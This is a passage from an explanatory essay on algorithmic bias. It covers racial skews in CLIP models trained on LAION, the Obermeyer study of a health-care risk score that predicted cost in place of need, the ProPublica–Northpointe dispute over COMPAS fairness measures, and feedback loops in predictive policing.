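Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, tested CLIP models on 597 faces from the Chicago Face Database. The database's photographers had control that Wu and Zhang lacked, and photographed everyone in the same grey T-shirt against the same white background. The researchers used only pictures with a neutral expression, and the people pictured had stated their own race and gender. The models could assign each face one of eight descriptions: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal or suspicious person. All except "human being" came from a test that OpenAI had run on its own model.

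The audit compared two models of the same design, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on LAION-2B-en. "Criminal" was the top label for 21.2% of Black women's faces with the smaller dataset and 41.3% with the larger one. For Black men, it rose from 14.0% to 77.4%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, also rose, from 73.9% to 75.4%, so a developer who looked only at that score would have preferred the second model.

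*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 14 models and found a decrease rather than an increase in the smaller designs.

| Model design | Parameters | Black men labelled "criminal", LAION-400M | Black men labelled "criminal", LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 151 million | 99.5% | 79.6% |
| ViT-B-16 | 150 million | 89.0% | 49.5% |
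| ViT-L-14 | 428 million | 14.0% | 77.4% |

The smaller models improved with more data, but they had started out terribly. Even the best model after the increase in data labelled about half of the Black men criminal, compared with 27% of white men and 10% of Asian men. Only three designs were available in both versions, so it is hard to know whether model size explains why the results moved in different directions. The two audits' results also differ for the "human being" label. In the 2023 audit, its share of top labels fell by half with the larger collection, while in the 2024 paper it rose for every group. The 2023 result comes from the largest design alone, which may account for some of the difference.

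The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, either. To get more data, LAION's makers lowered their similarity threshold from 0.30 to 0.28. An automatic detector flagged 0.298% of sampled captions as hateful in the smaller collection and 0.344% in the larger one. The second model was therefore trained on a larger and somewhat different selection of the web. The audits do establish that a model trained on a web-scale collection can label people of some races criminal much more often than others, in photographs where clothing and background cannot explain the difference. Adding languages does not seem to help. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) found stronger crime-related skews in multilingual CLIP models than in single-language ones, even for English, French and Spanish, which have plenty of captions.

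### From the captions to the model

To find out how much of a model's bias comes from its data, a researcher needs to know who appears in the data. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million image addresses from the English and multilingual parts of the newer LAION collection. Fewer than half still worked, and those images contained 79,902 usable faces. Men, white people and adults aged 20 to 39 were over-represented. Men were over-represented among angry faces and women among happy ones. The paper gives a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but one of its two face-analysis programs put the share of men at 57 to 61% and the other at over 70%. As with the Facebook survey, the margin covers sampling error but not measurement error.

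Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled nearly all of the older collection. A detection program drew boxes around 277 million people, and the researchers discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, which left 200 million. Three existing image-and-language models then labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models had agreed on, and trained a classifier on most of them. This classifier then labelled all 200 million. For race, the researchers first searched the captions for words linked to seven groups, then followed a similar procedure.

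The race classifier matched 87.4% of the labels in its held-out test, but that test included only pictures whose labels three models had already agreed on. Two people also labelled 648 pictures. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For race, it was 0.654 between the two people and 0.638 on average between a person and the classifier, so the classifier agreed with the people almost as well as they agreed with each other. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that perceived race is to a substantial degree subjective, so a better classifier could not make these labels much more accurate. The labels can still be useful for describing how a collection portrays people, which is what Girrbach and colleagues intend them for.

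The researchers next looked at images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. Men appeared in these images 57% more often than in the whole collection, Black people 51% more often and people who looked Middle Eastern 206% more often. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. A model trained to match such images with their captions could learn to associate some faces with crime.

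Girrbach and colleagues could measure how gender bias passes from data to model. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they took the images that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured whether a CLIP model trained on the collection placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men. A straight line fitted to the two measures accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words in the model's bias (an R² of 0.57 to 0.71), depending on the pictures used for the test. They repeated the analysis with two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, asking for 100 pictures per word and counting the women, and got R² values of 0.64 and 0.63.

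The researchers summarize this by saying that 60 to 70% of gender bias is predictable from the data. That percentage is R², which measures how closely the points fit a straight line, not what share of the bias the data caused. If a model exactly doubled the gender lean of every word, the points would still lie on a straight line and R² would be 1, even though half of the bias came from the model's amplification. No one retrained a model on altered captions to see whether its bias changed. Still, the fit across more than two thousand words is strong evidence that the model's associations closely follow its captions.

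Some of the remaining variation may also come indirectly from the data. If "welder" often appears in captions alongside "mechanic", and "mechanic" mostly accompanies pictures of men, a model could associate "welder" with men even if it saw few pictures of welders. Training may also exaggerate or weaken associations, and how much may depend on the training method engineers choose. Replacing the straight line with a curve raised R² by only one to three percentage points, so a simple curve explains little of the remaining variation. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. The evidence connecting crime captions to the "criminal" labels in the audits is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the evidence for gender.

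### Reading personality from faces

Researchers and companies have continued trying to infer character from faces. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) lists systems said to detect personality, political views or sexual orientation from a photograph, and names Faception as a company that sells them. Undark's *Facing Facts* (2017) describes a study in which Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang of Stanford University suggested that a program could tell from dating-site photographs whether someone was gay.

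Kosinski has defended the study as a warning to gay people about what others could do with the technology. That warning could be justified even if facial structure reveals nothing, since a hostile government could use grooming or pose just as well. The scientific claim is harder to defend. Scientific American reports that in one early study people guessed men's sexual orientation correctly 58% of the time from dating-site pictures, where chance was 50%, but only 52% of the time from pictures friends had posted. For guesses about wealth, accuracy fell from 57% with dating-site pictures to 51.5% with standardized ones. Most of the information seems to have come from how people chose to present themselves.

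Psychologists have a sounder, more modest use for these models in studying what impression a face makes, because people's ratings are the right labels for that. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that CLIP models trained on larger datasets more closely reproduced the pattern of human impressions. They think such models may help scientists study prejudice. But an employer could not use even an accurate model of this kind to identify trustworthy people, because it predicts only how trustworthy they look.

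Sublime's main objection is that these systems treat correlations as causes, but a prediction doesn't need a causal link. A bank can use a late phone bill to predict default without believing that the bill causes it. The correlation does have to persist where the bank uses it, and the bank should know whether its own decisions created it. An article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reports that trustworthy-looking borrowers are more likely to get loans and pay lower interest on them. Lower interest makes a loan easier to repay, so these borrowers might default less often even if they were no more reliable than anyone else. If the bank added photographs to its loan records, a model could learn that trustworthy-looking faces predict repayment, and a test on held-out loans would confirm it.

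## Cost in place of need: a health-care risk score

A model can predict its target accurately, even for new people, and still mislead its users because the target is not what they care about. This happened with a commercial score that US health systems use to find patients who need "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on a score to decide who should get one. In the Commonwealth Fund's 2023 interview *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, the doctor and researcher Ziad Obermeyer said the product's maker estimated that it screened 70 million people a year.

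*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the score at a large academic hospital. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured. The hospital's health system automatically put forward for the programme anyone whose score was above the 97th percentile. It asked doctors to consider patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, and the rest were not considered.

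### Sicker at the same score

The researchers measured illness mainly by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Test results also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and cholesterol, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia. Their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a difference that earlier research links to a 30% difference in mortality.

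Someone who looked only at who was selected could have missed the bias and even thought the score favoured Black patients, who made up 17.7% of the group above the automatic threshold but only 11.9% of the sample. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated equal treatment of equal illness by repeatedly swapping a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

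The simulation behind the second figure used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which a real score has to predict from the previous year's records, and it swapped patients in one direction only. The figure is therefore not a forecast of what a better score would achieve.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong quantity

The model used a year of insurance claims, with each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The developers left race out. They trained the model to predict total medical spending the following year, and health systems treated the result as a prediction of need. Obermeyer points out in the interview that no dataset has a variable called "get sick". Illness appears in blood pressure readings, hospital stays, prescriptions and other data, and a developer who predicts cost doesn't have to work out how to combine them.

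The model predicted cost well for both groups. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 on average, and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A score is calibrated when people who receive it go on to have the outcome it predicts, and this score was calibrated almost equally well for the two groups.

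But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

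Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel to a clinic or get time off work, and that some Black patients distrust the health system or receive worse treatment from it. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors. Those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Obermeyer and colleagues' own data don't show how much each cause contributes.

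Suppose a white man and a Black woman have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. He saw his specialists regularly last year and had a planned operation, and his care cost $12,000. She lives two bus rides from the clinic and missed most of her appointments, and her care cost $8,000. The model has learned to predict next year's cost as $2,000 plus 80% of last year's, which gives $11,600 for him and $8,400 for her. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, he gets a nurse and she does not. If their bills a year later come to exactly $11,600 and $8,400, an auditor who compares the predictions with the bills will find no error.

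Under this formula, a patient qualifies if their care cost at least $10,000 last year. He would qualify with four conditions, because each of his costs $3,000 to treat, while she would need five at $2,000 each.

The formula does not include race, and adding it would not have helped her, because a model trained to predict cost would only have used her race to predict her low costs more accurately. The score had almost no statistical bias as an estimate of spending but a large bias as an estimate of illness, and training on millions more insurance claims would have reproduced that bias.

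### Three targets compared

To test how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models, again without race, that differed only in what they predicted. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The researchers trained the models on two-thirds of the data, then used the remaining third to look at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

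| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own target best, but never by more than about four percentage points. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. A developer who compared the models only on how well they predicted would have seen little reason to worry about the choice of target.

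Total cost was a doubtful target even for a hospital that wanted to save money. According to the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues review, care management programmes save money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on things like primary care. The patients selected by the model of avoidable costs accounted for more of the spending that such a programme might prevent, and they included about 50% more Black patients than those selected by the model of total cost.

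The hospital's doctors, who made many of the enrolment decisions, did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The share would have been 26.9% if the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions had been chosen at each level of the score.

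### Repairing a score and repairing a person

The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. After they presented it, the manufacturer repeated the test on its own national data, covering 3.7 million insured patients, and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

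Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the study, drew an optimistic lesson from this in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019). He compared the work with a hiring study that he and Marianne Bertrand had published 15 years earlier, in which they answered real job advertisements with invented résumés. Résumés with typically white names received 50% more calls for interviews than those with typically Black names. The hiring study took months of faxing résumés and setting up voicemail numbers, whereas testing the health score was a statistical exercise, comparable to checking its output for one patient after another, hundreds of thousands of times.

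The two problems differed just as much in how they could be repaired. The hiring study showed discrimination on average but couldn't identify which firms were at fault, and training people to notice their prejudices seems to have had a modest effect at best, whereas a developer can retrain a model. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in an earlier paper that building an algorithm forces its makers to be specific, which exposes trade-offs among values that people can otherwise leave vague. The table of targets is a good example of this specificity, and nobody could produce a similar table for a hiring manager's idea of a promising candidate.

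A well-chosen target can even correct prejudice already in medicine. In the interview, Obermeyer describes a model that he and his colleagues trained on knee X-rays, using the patient's own report of pain as the label instead of a radiologist's grade. The model's predictions accounted for pain better than radiologists' grades did, and the improvement was greatest for Black patients. The grading system came from studies of white male coal miners in England in the 1940s and 1950s.

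The evidence for the health score's repair is limited. The 84% comes from a test on stored records, and in the 2019 paper, putting the improved version into use was still a goal. Mullainathan reports that many health systems accepted the team's offer of free help with building a fairer score. By 2023 Obermeyer had worked with several other insurers and found that all of their cost-predicting algorithms were biased. He thought the same remedy worked there or could be expected to work. None of this measures whether more sick Black patients got a nurse, or whether their health improved.

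Mullainathan says the argument depends on "proper regulation", which he says the United States lacks. He wants companies to keep the data they use to build and test their algorithms, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine that data.

### Whether an outsider could have found the fault

Testing the score was easy only because the researchers had its inputs, outputs and target, together with the medical records and bills of the people it scored. They note that researchers who study commercial algorithms usually have to work from outside and guess at the cause of any disparity they find. An outsider with only the scores and the bills would have concluded that this score was fair, because the disparity appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with laboratory results and diagnoses.

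The employers in the hiring study were easier for outsiders to test than the risk score. Anyone could have sent those employers invented applications without their permission, but an outsider could not have submitted invented patients to the score. The manufacturer had the data to find the problem, but according to the published account, it ran the test only after outside researchers brought it their results. This kind of secrecy matters even more when a government does the scoring, as it did with welfare checks in the Netherlands.

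### Who decides what need is

The number of chronic conditions a patient has measures need better than cost does, but it is still a proxy. A condition enters the count only when a doctor diagnoses it, so patients who seldom see a doctor probably have illnesses that nobody has recorded. The real gap between Black and white patients may therefore have been larger than the study found. A count also gives well-controlled high blood pressure the same weight as kidney failure. The manufacturer's repaired index combined health with cost, so someone had to decide how much weight to give each.

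The sickest patients may not be the ones who should get the places. Health systems want to help the patients who would benefit most, and they assume that these are the ones with the greatest needs. But a man in the last weeks of cancer may be the sickest person on the list and gain little from a nurse who helps him manage his diabetes, while a less sick woman might avoid years of complications. A trial could estimate who benefits, but someone would first have to decide whether benefit means longer life, fewer hospital stays or lower bills.

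California has made some of these decisions in public. Its *Welfare and Institutions Code* requires algorithms that assess risk in Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people on low incomes, to use more than cost and past use of services, in order to reduce racial and other biases. The *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) describes the score that the state's Department of Health Care Services has built. Ten separate models for adults and children predict adverse health events, social problems such as unstable housing, and "underutilization", which means not getting care that a person's condition calls for. A cost model would have predicted low costs for the woman who missed her appointments, but here the missed care could raise her score.

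DHCS also includes race among the inputs, which Obermeyer argues can be fairer than leaving it out. He says that having no recorded family history of breast cancer is weaker evidence of low risk for a Black woman than for a white woman, because the Black woman's relatives may have had the disease without ever being diagnosed. A screening model that leaves out race will treat the missing history as equally strong evidence for both women.

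After the models were built, DHCS still had to decide which members to call high-risk. It limited the high-risk group to about 10% of members, to match what health plans could handle, and considered three ways of setting the thresholds. The first would have given each model an equal number of places in the high-risk group, and the second would have found the most future cases overall. The working group chose the third, under which each model finds a similar share of the cases it is meant to predict, partly because this kept every type of risk represented and performed well across racial, language and other groups. More data could have helped the working group predict the results of each option, but the working group would still have had to decide which result it preferred.

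The chosen thresholds flag 23% of the adults who go on to have one of the predicted outcomes within a year, and about 57% of the adults they flag have one. The models still rely on insurance claims and enrolment records, so they miss illnesses that no doctor has recorded. DHCS's *About RSST* says that health plans will have to assess everyone the score places in the high-risk group, but the August 2026 document says decisions about formal adoption are still to come.

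### How hospitals check their scores

US hospitals usually buy the predictive models they use. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of hospitals used such models in 2024, and that about 87% of those hospitals used them to identify high-risk outpatients. Of the hospitals that used models, 74% had checked at least some of them for bias. The share that had checked all or most rose from 44% to 57% in a year.

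The hospitals reported these checks themselves, and their answers don't show whether they checked against illness or against cost. A hospital that had compared the 2019 score with its patients' bills could truthfully have reported a check for bias, and it would have found almost no bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in 2023, hospitals that used models for outpatient follow-up were less likely to report local tests than hospitals that used them to predict risks for inpatients. The score that Obermeyer studied was meant for outpatient follow-up.

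Obermeyer said in 2023 that health organisations exercised "shockingly little" oversight of their algorithms. Most of those he had dealt with had no list of the algorithms they used and nobody responsible for them. When he suggested making a list and testing each algorithm on the task it was supposed to perform, every organisation replied that it sounded like a lot of work. In the 2024 survey, 66% of hospitals using predictive models had a committee or task force to evaluate them, so there has probably been some progress since.

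Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, finds that hospitals are still adopting AI faster than they build ways to detect unfairness, while the federal government narrows its requirements. He thinks the executives who buy these tools have the most direct power to change them. He offers these executives a checklist for auditing a product before purchase and sample contract clauses. Large hospitals are better able to use that power. Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive models, and less likely to test them on their own patients when they did.

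## Predicting re-arrest: the COMPAS score and police records

Researchers found the fault in the health-care score because the hospital kept diagnoses and blood tests separately from its bills. A score that predicts crime is harder to check, because for most crimes the police keep the only records. The best-known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the company Northpointe developed. Courts in several parts of the United States consult it when deciding on pretrial release, sentences and parole. In the Loomis case of 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use it in sentencing even though its formula is secret.

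Most defendants in Broward County, Florida, answer the COMPAS questionnaire when they arrive at the jail. According to *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021), it asks about earlier arrests, crime among friends and family, work, housing, drug use and personality, but not about race. The software turns the answers into several scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The main score in dispute predicts whether a person will commit a new offence within two years, and Broward County mainly uses it to decide whom to release before trial.

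### Two ways to count the same errors

In 2014 Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, warned that risk scores might be adding to unjust disparities in the courts, and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not, so the news organisation ProPublica ran its own study. It obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and checked whether each defendant was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for 7,214 defendants, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of re-arrest.

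| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they had a new arrest, then compared their COMPAS scores. Among those with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). The opposite error, a low score for someone who did have a new arrest, was much more common among white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people.

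Northpointe compared re-arrest rates among the defendants whom COMPAS had flagged, which were 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. This rate is the positive predictive value (PPV). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed that the PPV was about equal for the two groups at the disputed thresholds. The scores were also roughly calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score had new arrests at about the same rate. COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities, so they can't be calibrated in a stricter sense.

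The two sides used the same kind of records, and no arithmetic error on either side explains their disagreement. They disagreed because they were answering different questions. A defendant who will not be re-arrested wants to know how likely the score is to flag people like him, while a judge looking at a flagged defendant wants to know how likely the flag is to be right.

Chouldechova found that the imbalance in errors remained at a higher threshold, which addresses some critics' objection that ProPublica should have counted only high scores. Criminal history does not fully explain the imbalance either. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge.

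Barenstein (2019) made a more serious criticism in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. The journalists had meant to include only people they could follow for two years, but they applied the cut-off date wrongly and kept too many people with new arrests. As a result, 45.1% of the defendants in ProPublica's data had a new arrest, when the share should have been 36.2%. The mistake inflates the positive predictive values. It hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people who had the same outcome, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

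### Why both sides can be right

Chouldechova showed that the two counts are linked by a formula, which takes only a few steps to derive. Let p be a group's base rate, here the share of its members who will have a new arrest. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of those people whom the score fails to flag. In a group of N people, the score therefore makes p × (1 − FNR) × N correct flags. The PPV is the share of all flags that are correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by (1 − p) × N, the number of people who will have no new arrest, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

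FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value of 0.60 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 50%, so 500 people will have a new arrest and the score flags 325 of them. Since those 325 are 60% of all flags, the score also flags about 217 of the 500 people who will have no new arrest, a false positive rate of about 43%. In the second group, the base rate is 40%, so the score flags 260 of the 400 people who will have a new arrest and about 173 of the other 600, a false positive rate of about 29%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the score misses the same share of people who will have a new arrest, but someone who will not have one is about 1.5 times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

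In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The gap in false positive rates was wider than in the example because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who had a new arrest. If it had missed 48% of them, as it did for white defendants, and the PPV had stayed the same, the formula would give a false positive rate of 33% for Black defendants, below the actual 45% but still well above the 23% for white defendants.

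A developer can choose which measure of accuracy differs by race. Chouldechova calculated that for Black defendants to have the same false positive rate as white defendants, with flags equally reliable for both, the score would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later re-arrested. That would make it much less useful. Alternatively, a court could set a higher threshold for Black defendants and accept that flags are less reliable for one race than the other. But then a Black and a white defendant with the same score could be treated differently, which many people would also call unfair.

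How much the imbalance matters depends on what the court does with a flag. If a flag adds twelve months to a sentence, the 21-percentage-point gap means that, among defendants who would never have been arrested again, Black defendants serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants. If a flag brings help with finding work, as some programmes intend, Black defendants in this group would get more help.

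Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, the average score of people who go on to have the outcome is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of people who do not.

These conflict because a calibrated score's average over a group equals the group's base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people in the group who will have the outcome and y the average score of those who will not. Then p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect score, where x is 1 and y is 0, so the fraction on the right is undefined.

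All three conditions can therefore hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. A score can nearly meet them only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. Chouldechova's formula has the same exceptions, although a yes-or-no flag only has to be right about everyone it flags, even if it misses other people who are re-arrested. Neither exception was close to holding in Broward County.

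A parole board that wrote down its own estimates would face the same conflict, and more data would not remove it unless the data made prediction almost perfect. COMPAS can apply one rule to everyone and predict arrests equally well for both races, but people who look at the same table can still disagree about whether it is biased.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Hedden thinks the conflict is less troubling than it looks, because most of the conflicting measures are not requirements of fairness. In his example, each person gets a random coin, labeled with its chance of landing heads, and goes to one of two rooms at random. A program reads each label and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. Nobody could reasonably complain that the program treats them unfairly because of their room.

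Room A has twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The program wrongly predicts heads for three of the ten who get tails in room A, and for four of the ten in room B. It wrongly predicts tails for one of the ten who get heads in room A, and for four of the ten in room B. It makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are closer to fifty-fifty.

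Hedden checks eleven measures of fairness that researchers have proposed, and the program fails all of them except calibration. The ten it fails include equal false positive rates and also equal positive predictive value, since that value is 75% in room A and 60% in room B. The argument therefore counts against one of Northpointe's defences as much as against ProPublica's charge. Hedden does not think that calibration alone would make a score fair.

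Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the example leaves out what makes scores like COMPAS objectionable. The label on a coin describes that particular coin, and anyone can check it by tossing the coin many times. A court can't repeatedly release the same defendant to see what happens, so COMPAS has to rely on what other, similar people did. They think people have some right to be treated as individuals, and that this kind of prediction infringes it. If so, a fair system may have to meet further conditions on who is harmed by its mistakes, possibly including equal error rates. Their reply shows that an example about coins can't settle what fairness requires of COMPAS. But their case for further conditions depends on the moral claim about individuals, and someone who rejects that claim has no reason yet to demand equal error rates.

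Hedden also has a version without coins, in which any well-calibrated algorithm predicts loan defaults or re-arrest, and the people it scores go into two rooms at random. The error rates may still differ between the rooms, even though the room doesn't affect anyone's score. But in large rooms a random split would make the error rates almost equal, so it can't explain a gap of 21 points among thousands of defendants. Race is connected with the questionnaire answers, the arrests, or both. Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression and influences people's lives, and that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness even if they are not unfair in themselves.

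A score can be calibrated for race but not for sex, age or neighbourhood, and only a perfect score is calibrated for every possible group. Because everyone belongs to many groups at once, Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the frequent defence that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. In ProPublica's data, 61.2% of men with a high score had a new arrest within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. A judge who reads a Black woman's score of 9 as the average risk of Black defendants with that score will probably overestimate her risk. Northpointe offers a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Even a score calibrated for both race and sex would leave out age, and the judge can't determine from statistics alone which groups matter, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

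### What the label records

Everyone in this argument has so far treated a new arrest as a new crime. Northpointe refers to a new "offense" in its guide, but in a 2009 study of its own score it counted arrests that led to a charge. Many crimes never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, and warns that her own results could be misleading if police are more likely to catch offenders in one group than in another.

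Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 5% of each group, or 50 people, commit an offence during the year. The police patrol the first group's streets more heavily and record 20% of its offenders, compared with 10% in the second group, so their files contain 10 offenders from the first group and 5 from the second. A model trained on the files will rate people in the first group as twice as likely to offend. A test on held-out records will support this rating, as it did for the face classifiers, because the same police produced those records. The model will also be calibrated, since its predictions match the rate at which each group ends up in the files.

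The same files can make an accurate score look inaccurate and biased. Suppose a score flagged exactly the 50 offenders in each group. An auditor who checked it against the files would find that 20% of its flags were right in the first group and only 10% in the second, and might conclude that it was biased against the second group. The auditor would also find false positive rates of 4.0% and 4.5%, although the true rates were zero.

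Nobody knows how much of the difference between the recorded base rates in Broward County, 51% and 39%, comes from policing. Court records alone can't show whether the police were more likely to catch Black defendants who offended again. If they were, the true base rates are closer together than the recorded ones, and some of the conflict between the fairness measures comes from the labels.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

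Drug use is one of the few offences measured separately from police records, because public health surveys cover it. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied the results of a national survey to a simulated population that matched the residents of Oakland, California, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. They then compared these estimates with police records. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but recorded drug arrests were concentrated in two areas with mostly poor and non-white residents. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

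Lum and Isaac ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells software for deciding where police should patrol the next day. The algorithm assumes that one crime makes others nearby more likely for a while, much as earthquakes do, and it uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. The company's founders described it as race-neutral. In the simulation, it mostly sent officers back to the areas that already had the most arrests. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

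In another simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added these crimes to the data for the following days. The predicted crime rate in the targeted areas then kept rising further above the rate elsewhere.

PredPol responded in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it does not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a good reason to leave them out, but by giving it PredPol also concedes the main point about arrest records. The Oakland study can't show how far the problem extends to burglary or car theft, which victims usually report. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the argument was about police records in general, since neighbourhoods also differ in how often residents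 report crime.

Another objection was that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, not dealing, and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes. The survey-based map is still an estimate, and open dealing might explain part of the concentration, but the simulation with 20% more crime doesn't depend on the map.

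PredPol's founders studied data from Los Angeles and, according to The Markup (2021), found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. If so, the software was no worse than the analysts. But the analysts may have relied on the same records, so the comparison doesn't show that either sent officers where the crime was.

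### How a small difference runs away

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically what happens when patrols produce the data that direct later patrols. Their model has one police officer, two districts, A and B, and an urn that holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer sees a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

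When the two districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls should settle at a half, but it settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If the old records show more crime in one district, the new ones probably will too, and the officer may never learn that the districts have the same crime rate.

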